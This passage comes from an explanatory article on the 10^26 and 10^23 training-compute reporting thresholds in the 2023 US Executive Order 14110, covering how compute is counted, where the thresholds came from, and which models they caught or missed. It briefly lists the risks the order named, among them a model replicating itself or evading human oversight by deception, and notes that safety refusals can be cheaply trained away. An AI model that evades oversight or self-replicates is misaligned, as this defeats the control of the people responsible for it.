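# The Compute Thresholds in the 2023 US Executive Order on AI: 10^26 Operations in General, 10^23 for Biology

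## What the order required and how training operations are counted

Executive Order 14110 was a US presidential directive on artificial intelligence that Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024), a Congressional Research Service report, counts more than 100 tasks that the order gave to over 50 federal bodies. One task required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies building the most powerful AI models. The order identified these models using two thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The general threshold was 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and applied to any model. The biology threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, and applied to models trained primarily on biological sequence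 data, which records the order of units in DNA, RNA or proteins.

Crossing either limit triggered a duty to report, but not a licence requirement, a ban or a limit on release. A senior official said on the day of signing that the provision would not restrict or remove any existing tool, as Axios reported in *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* (2023). In the fact sheet *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the White House presented the reports as a way to ensure that systems were safe before companies made them public, but nothing in the reporting provisions made release depend on the results. Within days of the signing, Paul Scharre wrote that the order left open what would happen if the government judged a company's safety measures inadequate. He made the point in *Executive Order on the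 Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a clause-by-clause commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

### Who had to report, and what

Section 4.2(a) of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports under the Defense Production Act. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) identifies two groups that had to report: developers of potential "dual-use foundation models", a term the order defined, and holders of very large computing clusters.

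The duty on developers covered companies that were developing such a model or "demonstrating an intent to develop" one, and it lasted as long as the work did. A company had to describe any training under way or planned, and the physical and digital defences that kept sophisticated attackers from tampering with it. It had to state who owned and who possessed the model's weights, and how it protected them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The company also had to report the results of red-team testing, in which testers deliberately look for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities, and what it had done to fix the problems they found.

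That last item came with a timing problem. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards agency inside Commerce, was to write the guidance for red-team tests, but its deadline was 26 July 2024, six months after the reports were due to begin. For the interval, companies had to send the results of any tests they had run on certain subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
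- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate or spread itself

The word "any" matters because a company that had run no such test had no results to send. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) interpret the order as requiring companies only to report on model testing and weight security, not to carry them out. They expected the reporting requirement to push companies into doing both anyway, since a firm with nothing to report would look irresponsible to its regulator. That is a plausible guess, but they offered no evidence of companies changing their behaviour.

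The reporting duty for computing clusters applied more widely. Any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if no one had yet trained a large model on it.

Section 4.2(b) set the 10^26 and 10^23 limits for models and the criteria for computing clusters. A cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected (directly or through one another) by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. Tim Fist of CNAS calculated that this capacity required around 50,000 of the best AI chips of late 2023, about three times the capacity that had probably trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. A smaller data centre could still train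 a leading model, but more slowly. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help regulate AI, likewise concludes that the government would learn about the country's most significant infrastructure from the cluster reports but would miss some clusters capable of frontier training.

This gap made little difference for American developers, who still had to report a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, even on a modest cluster. It mattered more for foreign customers of US cloud providers. In section 4.2(c), Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring those providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The interim test covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster at the 10^20 limit. As Fist pointed out, a foreign developer could avoid being reported by renting a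 smaller cluster and training for longer.

The figures in the order were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined the technical conditions, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary was then to update the conditions regularly. Scharre took this as an answer to the common complaint that any fixed compute threshold would go out of date in such a fast-moving field.

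### The definition behind the numbers

Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data, without human labels). The model must also have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training sets, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it must perform at a high level, or be one that "could be easily modified" to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

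The order gives three examples of such tasks. One is substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is powerful offensive hacking that automatically finds and exploits vulnerabilities across many targets. The last is evading human control or oversight by deception or obfuscation. Scharre called all three somewhat speculative in November 2023 but noted early signs of the abilities in the best models.

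A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards that blocked access to its dangerous abilities. Scharre's explanation is that training a foundation model cost tens of millions of dollars, but someone who had the finished model could often train the refusals out of it for a few hundred.

The definition is hard to apply as a legal test because it depends on what a model can do, and a developer cannot be sure of that before training. A company can, however, calculate the number of training operations from its own plans. The order therefore used training compute as a stand-in, and during the interim period the duty applied to "any model" above the limits. The stand-in matched the definition fairly well for large general-purpose models but less well for biological ones, which are often smaller and narrower.

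### A total, not a speed

Both model thresholds apply to the total number of operations used in training, however long it takes. The cluster threshold is a rate, measured in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled; in that comparison, a chip's performance is the car's speed.

People often confuse total operations with operations per second. In September 2024 an Associated Press report, which ABC News carried as *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, gave the American threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", or 100 septillion calculations each second. No computer came near that speed, which would have taken a million clusters of the size the order made reportable, or some 50 billion chips at Fist's figure of 50,000 per cluster. Lawyers have made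 the same mistake about the European Union's thresholds, which are also totals. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes cumulative training compute as a number of operations per second. The abbreviation "FLOPs" probably adds to the confusion, because it can stand for floating-point operations or for floating-point operations per second. Floating-point numbers are the format in which computers usually hold non-whole numbers. Heim and Koessler write "FLOP" for the total and "FLOP/s" for the speed.

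An Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second in a common number format. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running at that rate for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 operations in a week would take roughly 530,000 of these chips, and reaching 10^23 would take about 530.

### The counting formula

Chips never run flat out for long, so developers usually estimate training compute from the design of the model. For the kind of network behind most language models, the standard rule is:

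training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Software cuts text into tokens, often words or parts of words, before a model processes it. The rule that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020).

Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020) derive the rule in an appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, making two operations. Training then runs backwards through the network to work out how to adjust it. This involves two further calculations, each requiring about as many operations as the forward pass, which brings the total to six operations per parameter for each token. The rule leaves out the attention mechanism, which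 relates tokens to one another, because it typically used less than 10% of the compute in the models they examined.

GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23 operations for GPT-3, using a slightly more exact parameter count. That is about a three-hundredth of the general threshold, but three times the biology threshold. A model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens drawn mainly from protein sequences, would have had to be reported.

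Now take a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26 operations

This one just crosses the general threshold. With 16 trillion tokens it would have come to 9.6 × 10^25 and stayed under.

The rule is still in use. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies it to a recent family of models, with the caution that "parameters" means active parameters, those used to process a given token. Nearly all parameters are active in the dense models of that study, but other designs send each token through only part of the network. If the trillion-parameter model above used a tenth of its parameters on each token, training on the same 17 trillion tokens would require about 10^25 operations, and its developer would not have had to report it under the general threshold.

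### Which operations count

The order defined an operation but gave no method for calculating the total. Under sections 3(m) and 3(r), the term covers any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point or whole numbers. Read literally, that includes storing a value, which the usual formula leaves out. No official standard explained how to count operations, but the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, proposed a method in its issue brief *Measuring Training Compute*. The forum would count every operation equally, regardless of the precision of the numbers, and would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

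It also accepts two ways of calculating the total, from the model's design or from the hardware. The hardware method multiplies the days of chip time by the chip's peak speed. It is quick but overstates the work done whenever chips sit partly idle. For a run that used 30% of its chips' capacity, the result would be more than three times too high. The forum considers the design formula more precise and suggests the hardware method for first assessments.

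The forum would leave out discarded versions of a model, and also recomputation, a technique in which developers save memory by calculating some intermediate results twice. Recomputing all of them adds about one forward pass, which raises the multiplier from 6 to 8. If this were counted, a model at 8 × 10^25 operations by the forum's method would come to almost 1.07 × 10^26, which is above the general threshold.

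The order did not say whether to count work done after the main training run. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on a large body of data. They found that later fine-tuning usually added around 1% and, setting aside one small robotics model, at most about 14%. The recitals of the EU's AI Act include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler thought the exact method unimportant while training compute was growing fourfold each year. They are surely right about models far above or below a threshold, but near it the method could decide whether a company had to report at all. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) called the question of which activities to count unresolved. It reported no known openly available guidelines except the forum's, which it described as representing industry interests.

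### Time and money at the two limits

The general threshold is a thousand times the biology threshold. A cluster exactly at the reporting limit, running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations and about 17 minutes to perform 10^23. Real training is slower. Fist assumed that the chips would achieve 30% of their maximum, which is typical for this kind of work, and estimated around 40 days for the general threshold. At the same rate, reaching the biology threshold would take just under an hour.

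The cost of computing scales in much the same way. At July 2023 prices, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in compute alone, so 10^23 cost about $100,000. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated $70 million for 10^26, which implies $70,000 for 10^23. They assumed that a developer could rent an Nvidia H100, the A100's successor, for $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic, and they excluded staff costs and all computation other than the final large training run. The number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips had been doubling about every 2.1 years, and at that pace the $100 million run of July 2023 would have cost half as much by late summer 2025. In 2023, only a well-funded company could afford to cross the general threshold, but a university laboratory with a good grant could afford the computing needed to cross the biology threshold.

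## The general threshold of 10^26 operations: origin, coverage and dispute

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used 10^26 operations as an example of a possible legal threshold in July 2023, three months before Biden signed the order. The paper's 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It dealt with "frontier" models, meaning broadly capable models whose abilities might seriously threaten public safety.

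In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues considered several ways to decide, before training, which models a law should cover, and recommended none of them. The simplest was to treat any foundation model trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations, as potentially dangerous. This rule is objective, and a developer can apply it to its own training plans. A company that can afford that much computing can probably also afford to comply. Anderljung and colleagues also expected compute to be a rough guide to danger, because models trained with more of it tended to have broader and deeper abilities.

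They also suggested 10^26 as an exemption. They wanted any definition a regulator chose to exclude models with no reasonable chance of being dangerous, so that small companies and universities would not have to wonder whether the law applied to them. Outside biology, the order used 10^26 both as a trigger, which requires some reason to suspect the models above it, and as an exemption, which requires some confidence in the models below it.

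Anderljung and colleagues gave no calculation linking 10^26 to any particular dangerous ability, and they conceded that a fixed threshold would become outdated. As methods improved, the same compute would produce more capable models, so models below the threshold would become more likely to be dangerous. They suggested lowering the threshold by a formula tied to new models' benchmark scores, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. Someone could also train a freely released model further until its total compute passed the threshold. To address this, they proposed minimal requirements on the release of models within a factor of 10 or 100 of the threshold. The order contained neither remedy, though it directed Commerce to keep the threshold up to date.

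The appendix also describes a threshold that would adjust automatically. Regulators would take the most capable model that had proved safe and cover only models likely to outperform it. But a newer model can use less compute and still be riskier because it has a better algorithm or better data. Regulators would have to judge which differences mattered, often from information that companies keep secret. They would not have to make that judgement with a fixed number, though it is a cruder measure.

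### RAND and the drafting

Six weeks before the order was signed, Jeff Alstott told a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023) that developers of models above 10^26 operations should have to protect them from theft and leaks. Alstott was a senior information scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, and had earlier worked at the White House. The only reason he gave for the figure was that it was "several times larger than any AI system made before".

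In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had gone well beyond testimony and helped write the order. Ted Cruz, the ranking member of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), recounted this reporting in a hostile letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, the following September. By Cruz's account, Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help with the drafting days before Biden signed. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. But Politico's sources said that RAND staff, including a senior information scientist (Alstott's title), had supplied "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4, which contains the thresholds.

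Only the extent of RAND's involvement is in dispute. Alstott's testimony shows that a RAND scientist favoured 10^26 before the order appeared, but not that he put the number in the order or took it from Anderljung and colleagues.

Cruz's accusations about motive are much less well supported. He alleged that the order protected established AI companies with ties to RAND and was part of a plan to control speech. Some of the ties are easy to verify. Matheny sat on the five-member trust that oversees Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), a summary of the Politico story, links Open Philanthropy to the technology billionaire Dustin Moskovitz. Cruz offered no evidence that the money or the trust affected the threshold.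 A limit of 10^26 placed the reporting duty on companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and spared their smaller rivals, which counts against his claim that the order protected established companies, even if large firms cope with paperwork more easily.

Cruz also wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, which is an overstatement. The order required only reports, while Alstott wanted independent assessments of frontier models, comparable to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, and envisioned holding back models that failed.

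### Which models crossed the line

When Biden signed the order, GPT-4 was the obvious model to compare with the threshold. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and its database *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% range of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. The general threshold was nearly five times the central estimate and more than twice the top of the range.

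*Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI the day after the signing, called the threshold arbitrary. It reported no known released model above the threshold but expected the next generation from OpenAI and its competitors to cross it. That forecast was reasonable given that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that pace, a developer would have reached 10^26 operations about a year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, but the first publicly known model to do so came almost two years after that release.

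| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 15 March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | 6 December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 |

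These are Epoch AI's estimates, from a table that runs to September 2025. The last three models are the only ones in that table above the general threshold, and all three came out after Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The highest estimate before that date is Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at half the threshold.

Some of these estimates are much more reliable than others. Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B to calculate its training compute with the usual formula. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Epoch AI combined benchmark scores with guesses about Google's hardware. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an underestimate of that size would put Gemini 1.0 Ultra above the threshold. Epoch AI has also substantially revised its estimate for GPT-4.5, which an earlier list put at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold.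 That list put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above the threshold, at 1.5 × 10^26, but marked the figure as speculative, with a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The later table omits Claude Opus 4.

Commerce could still have had reports to collect, because the duty to report began well before a model's release. Grok 3 was released four weeks after the order was revoked. According to *Compute-intensive models*, xAI trained it on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of at most 989 trillion operations per second in a common number format. Even at that peak rate, the run would have taken about 41 days. At the 41% of peak that Nvidia achieved on one of its own large models, it would have taken about 100 days and begun in early November 2024. So xAI almost certainly had a reportable run in progress while the order was in force. OpenAI probably did too, since it released GPT-4.5 ten days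 after Grok 3. Release dates don't show whether the companies filed the reports.

Less has been publicly known about the largest models since then. A 2026 summary by Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but many developers disclose too little for a direct estimate. One commenter on the forum LessWrong guessed, in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 may each have used 10 to 25 times the compute of the original GPT-4, which would be roughly 2 to 5 × 10^26 operations. The three models in the table are therefore best read as a minimum.

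### A proxy for risk

The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz objected most fiercely. He called compute thresholds a limit on "how much math you're allowed to do" and, as ABC News reported, asked what would happen if a cure for cancer needed a model of 10^26 operations. The order would have required the company to file reports but would not have stopped it from building the model. His question was a stronger objection to California's Senate Bill 1047, which he was also attacking and which used the same number as a threshold for safety-testing requirements.

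Horowitz also thought regulators were wrong to expect only a handful of big companies to make the most capable models, and projections give this view some support. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates past trends to about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. Even if investment stalls, it projects 61 by 2030. A rule that at first covered a few large developers would have reached many more models within several years unless Commerce raised the threshold.

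Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, objected to the measure itself. In a July 2024 paper she wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk, and that the thresholds as implemented would probably fail to reduce it. Hooker also co-wrote the paper that suggested 10^26, along with 23 others. That paper came with a notice that authorship did not mean endorsing every claim, so her co-authorship does not show that she supported the threshold.

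Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, thought the metric had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete because developers were getting more out of smaller models. He also pointed out that a widely used product can do more harm than a larger experimental model, and that training compute does not measure how many people will use a model.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the California bill, defended the threshold as a clear way to exempt models that, on the evidence available at the time, could not cause critical harm. He wrote that developers had already tested the released models for highly hazardous abilities. This was a good argument in 2024, but it gets weaker with every new model, because the tests covered particular models and a later one trained with the same compute may be able to do more.

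Anthony Aguirre, who directs the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, accepted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what their supporters wanted. But he considered compute the best measure available and thought its flaws were a poor reason for doing nothing. Heim and Koessler agree that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and would not use it alone to decide what safety measures a model needs. They would use it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then rely on tests of what those models can do. Compute suits this purpose partly because outsiders can verify it.

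That answers much of Hooker's complaint about this order. If the filter caught a harmless model, the developer only had to do some paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is harder to excuse, because that model then gets no closer look. The defence of compute as a filter therefore depends on how many capable models stay under the threshold.

### Capable models below the threshold

Since early 2025, many capable models have been trained with less compute than the general threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on the day the order was revoked. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, and it rivalled OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.0 × 10^24 operations, one twenty-fifth of the general threshold and about a fifth of GPT-4's total. An American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone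 can download, took a similar amount, an estimated 4.9 × 10^24 operations.

xAI had a large lead in compute but gained surprisingly little from it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. One suspected reason is that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements its rivals had found. Those rivals were spending heavily on experiments to find the best training recipe before starting a long run. The Frontier Model Forum's counting method would exclude most of those experiments, so a company can use far more compute to reach a capability than the total for its finished model suggests.

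Distillation creates a similar gap. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, and the small model gains some of the larger one's skill without repeating its training. DeepSeek released six such models alongside R1. The biggest started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which had taken about 6.9 × 10^24 operations, so it too was far below the threshold. If the larger model crossed the threshold, its developer has at least reported that one. If the larger model is foreign or also below the threshold, neither model is reported. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has used distillation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for example, denied rumours that a larger model had played a part in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

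The order did not say whether to count computation done after the main training run. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds, has made that question more important. DeepSeek built R1 by further training its V3 model, and the institute's estimates for the two imply that this stage added roughly 18% to the compute used for V3. Heim and Koessler had found that about 1% was typical. The LessWrong commenter thought some developers might have been using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the initial run by late 2025. A model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations in each stage would exceed the threshold, at 1.2 × 10^26, if both stages count, but would fall well below it if only the initial run does.

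The compute a model uses when it answers is the hardest development to account for in any training threshold. A reasoning model does better on difficult problems when it can work on them for longer, but none of that work is training. Epoch AI reports that the best scores on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason in this way. Epoch AI could often infer a conventional model's training compute from its benchmark scores, but it declined to do this for o1 and its successor o3 because their extra work when answering had changed the relationship between scores and training compute.

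Hooker's claim that there is no clear support for the proxy still looks too strong. One method estimates training compute from test scores to within a factor of 2.2 on average, which would not be possible if the two were unrelated. However, the relationship holds best among conventional models of about the same age, and a fixed legal threshold has to work for models of different ages and kinds.

The evidence also supports moving the threshold in either direction. Epoch AI's forecasters concluded that regulators would have to raise it or cope with a growing number of models, while Anderljung and colleagues had wanted it to fall as methods improved. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Raising the threshold keeps attention on the few most advanced developers, whose models may have new abilities, while lowering it keeps track of a given level of ability as that level takes less compute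 to reach. Lawmakers were still struggling with this in August 2026, when Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warned that too broad a definition would burden relatively benign models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had already identified 33 publicly disclosed models that met the European Union's threshold of 10^25, yet a threshold that low would still have missed both R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

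## The biology threshold of 10^23 operations: why it was lower, and what it caught and missed

The order does not explain why the threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, and no drafter or official seems to have explained it in public. According to Scharre's note in the CNAS commentary, officials chose the general threshold of 10^26 to capture future systems but not existing ones. That reason does not apply to the biology threshold, because at least one biological model had already passed 10^23 when Biden signed the order. Alstott, the RAND scientist who had suggested 10^26 to the Senate, named biosecurity as a particular concern in the same testimony but proposed no separate threshold for biological models. His biological proposals dealt with the companies and machines that make synthetic DNA.

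The order also required the Secretary of Defense to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on how AI, including models trained on biological data, could increase biosecurity risks. The Secretary had 120 days to sign the contract, so the threshold was set well before the study that might have supported it.

Among outside commentators, Fist thought the lower threshold was aimed at models built for one field, and that it made "a lot of sense" because such models were a clear way to do great harm with AI in the near term. Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that a model trained on biological sequences acquires dangerous biological abilities with less compute than a general language model does. Most of a general model's training is on other subjects, whereas a protein model is trained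 only on proteins.

The biology threshold was also lower because biological models were smaller. The largest known one in 2023 took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly a 170th of the general threshold, so a single limit of 10^26 would have caught none of them. Heim and Koessler put the usual gap between specialised biological tools and general-purpose models at a factor of about 100. Dividing 10^26 by 100 gives 10^24, so the order's limit of 10^23 was ten times stricter than this comparison suggests.

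*Breaking Down the Biden AI EO Screening DNA Synthesis and Biorisk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concluded that biological systems would get more oversight than general-purpose ones. That is true of models trained with the same compute, but many biological models were so small that they fell below even the lower threshold.

### Models above and below the threshold

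The model that had already passed 10^23 was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein language model, which learns patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot's underlying model learns patterns in text. According to Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *xTrimoPGLM*, it has 100 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives:

6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 operations

That is six times the biology threshold. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a January 2024 survey of nearly a hundred models, gives the same total and dates the training to the first half of 2023. The developers were Tsinghua University and BioMap, a biotechnology company based in China, so the US government probably could not have made them report. However, the paper places the project leader at BioMap's research arm in California, which might have given Commerce some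 hold over the company.

Meta's ESM2-15B fell just short of the threshold. It has 15 billion parameters and, by Chen and colleagues' account, trained on 1 trillion tokens, or about 9 × 10^22 operations. The ESM-2 family has been very influential. In a later survey, Epoch AI found 253 biological models that developers had made by further training an existing model, and 58 of them started from a version of ESM-2.

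Galactica, a language model for science with 120 billion parameters, took more than 10^23 operations to train. Its training data included protein and genetic databases, but most of it was text, so Epoch AI thought the model probably fell outside the biology threshold.

The clearest American case is ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, while the order was in force. Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, was larger but came out in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* puts Evo 2 at 2.25 × 10^24 operations, about double the largest version of ESM3. That implies roughly 1.1 × 10^24 operations for the largest ESM3, or about 11 times the threshold.

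According to John Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), only three publicly known models appeared to exceed 10^23 operations in 2024. These were xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. Halstead also says the threshold may have applied to only one existing model. The two statements are consistent if the threshold didn't cover Galactica, because of its text training data, or xTrimoPGLM-100B, because its developers were Chinese, which leaves ESM3.

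Halstead's count implies that the field's best-known tools were all below the threshold. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN help to design new ones, and Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), in *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities*, gave both as examples of biological design tools that concerned them. RoseTTAFold, another widely used structure predictor, shows how little compute such tools can need. It has 130 million parameters and trained for four weeks on eight chips. Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, calculated that this took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, about 1/270 of the biology threshold, and would have cost about $10,000.

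In early 2024, many more models seemed likely to cross the threshold soon. Epoch AI's first survey found that the compute used to train biological sequence models had grown by a factor of 8 to 10 each year for six years, and that more than a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. At that pace, a model trained with 10^22 operations would have a successor trained with 10^23 in about a year.

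Villalobos and Atanasov, who expanded Epoch AI's dataset to more than 360 models in 2025, found that training compute grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and notably more slowly afterwards. Growth also slowed among the largest models. Evo 2 used less than four times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM-100B, whose main training period had ended about 20 months before Evo 2's release. At the earlier rate, compute would have increased at least thirtyfold. Epoch AI's later survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024, and the few with compute estimates range from 10^17 to 10^24 operations.

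### What "primarily" meant, and other gaps

The biology threshold covered models trained using "primarily biological sequence data", but the order did not define "primarily". The natural reading is more than half, which leads to odd results. The youth advocacy group Encode Justice gave an example in its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, written when Commerce consulted on a permanent reporting rule. Suppose one model's training data is 60% biological, and another's is 40% biological but twice as large in total. The second model trains on a third more biological data than the first, yet only the first counts as primarily biological.

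Encode Justice supported a separate biology threshold and suggested two ways to fix it. Commerce could state an exact percentage of biological data, or drop the ratio and set a limit on the total quantity. The group admitted that a percentage would still miss large mixed models and that a fixed quantity would be vulnerable to advances in model design.

The order did not say whether to measure the share of biological data in tokens, database entries or operations, so even an exact percentage would have been ambiguous. It also did not say how to treat a general language model that a developer later trained on protein data. Epoch AI judged that one such model, based on Meta's LLaMA-7b, was not primarily biological, because its original training on text far outweighed the later training.

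Epoch AI also worked out how much biological data a general model could train on before that data exceeded half the total. The main public databases held around 7 billion protein sequences. At an average of 200 amino acids each, and one token per amino acid, that is about 1.4 trillion tokens. A model trained with 10^25 operations typically sees around 10 trillion tokens, so its developer could include all of these sequences and biology would still be only about 14% of the data. The model would not have been reportable, even though it used 100 times the compute of the biology threshold. Epoch AI thought it might match or outdo smaller, purely biological models that were reportable.

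A developer could also dilute the data on purpose. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence on AI and biological threats, warns that definitions based on the percentage of biological data are easy to manipulate. Adding an equal amount of text to a purely biological dataset would halve the biological share, though it would also roughly double the compute. There is no sign that any developer did this, and most of the models in Epoch AI's first survey trained only on biological sequences. This gap in the definition matters more for general-purpose models that also learn biology.

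The word "sequence" excluded other kinds of data. Designing small molecules, such as drugs, is one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's later survey, and models for it are usually trained on data about chemical compounds, not DNA, RNA or proteins. When Fist defended the biology threshold, his example of a dangerous narrow model was a drug-discovery system of this kind, which the threshold would not have covered however much compute it used. Encode Justice cited the same work as a sign that models far below the thresholds could be as dangerous as models above them.

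The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also fits biology badly, since it requires broad training data, a wide range of uses and at least tens of billions of parameters. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* points out that in March 2024 the original Evo, which could design DNA, RNA and proteins, was too small to meet the definition, with 7 billion parameters. The center still thought the definition could cover biological tools with a broad enough range of tasks, and it expected them to grow. The size requirement may not have mattered while the interim test was in force, because that test applied to "any model" above the limits. A 7-billion-parameter model would pass 10^23 operations if it trained on about 2.4 trillion tokens. But a company could have argued that the duty applied only to dual-use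 foundation models and that its model was too small to be one.

The rule on foreign customers of US cloud providers had no biology threshold, only the 10^26 limit and the cluster test. A foreign company could have rented American machines to train a model the size of xTrimoPGLM-100B, and the provider would not have had to report it. The rule probably left out biology because Biden based it on a national emergency over malicious cyber activity, and it was aimed at models that could be useful for such activity.

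### Whether compute tracks biological risk

A compute threshold for biology rests on the assumptions that more compute makes a model better at biological tasks and that a model better at those tasks is more dangerous.

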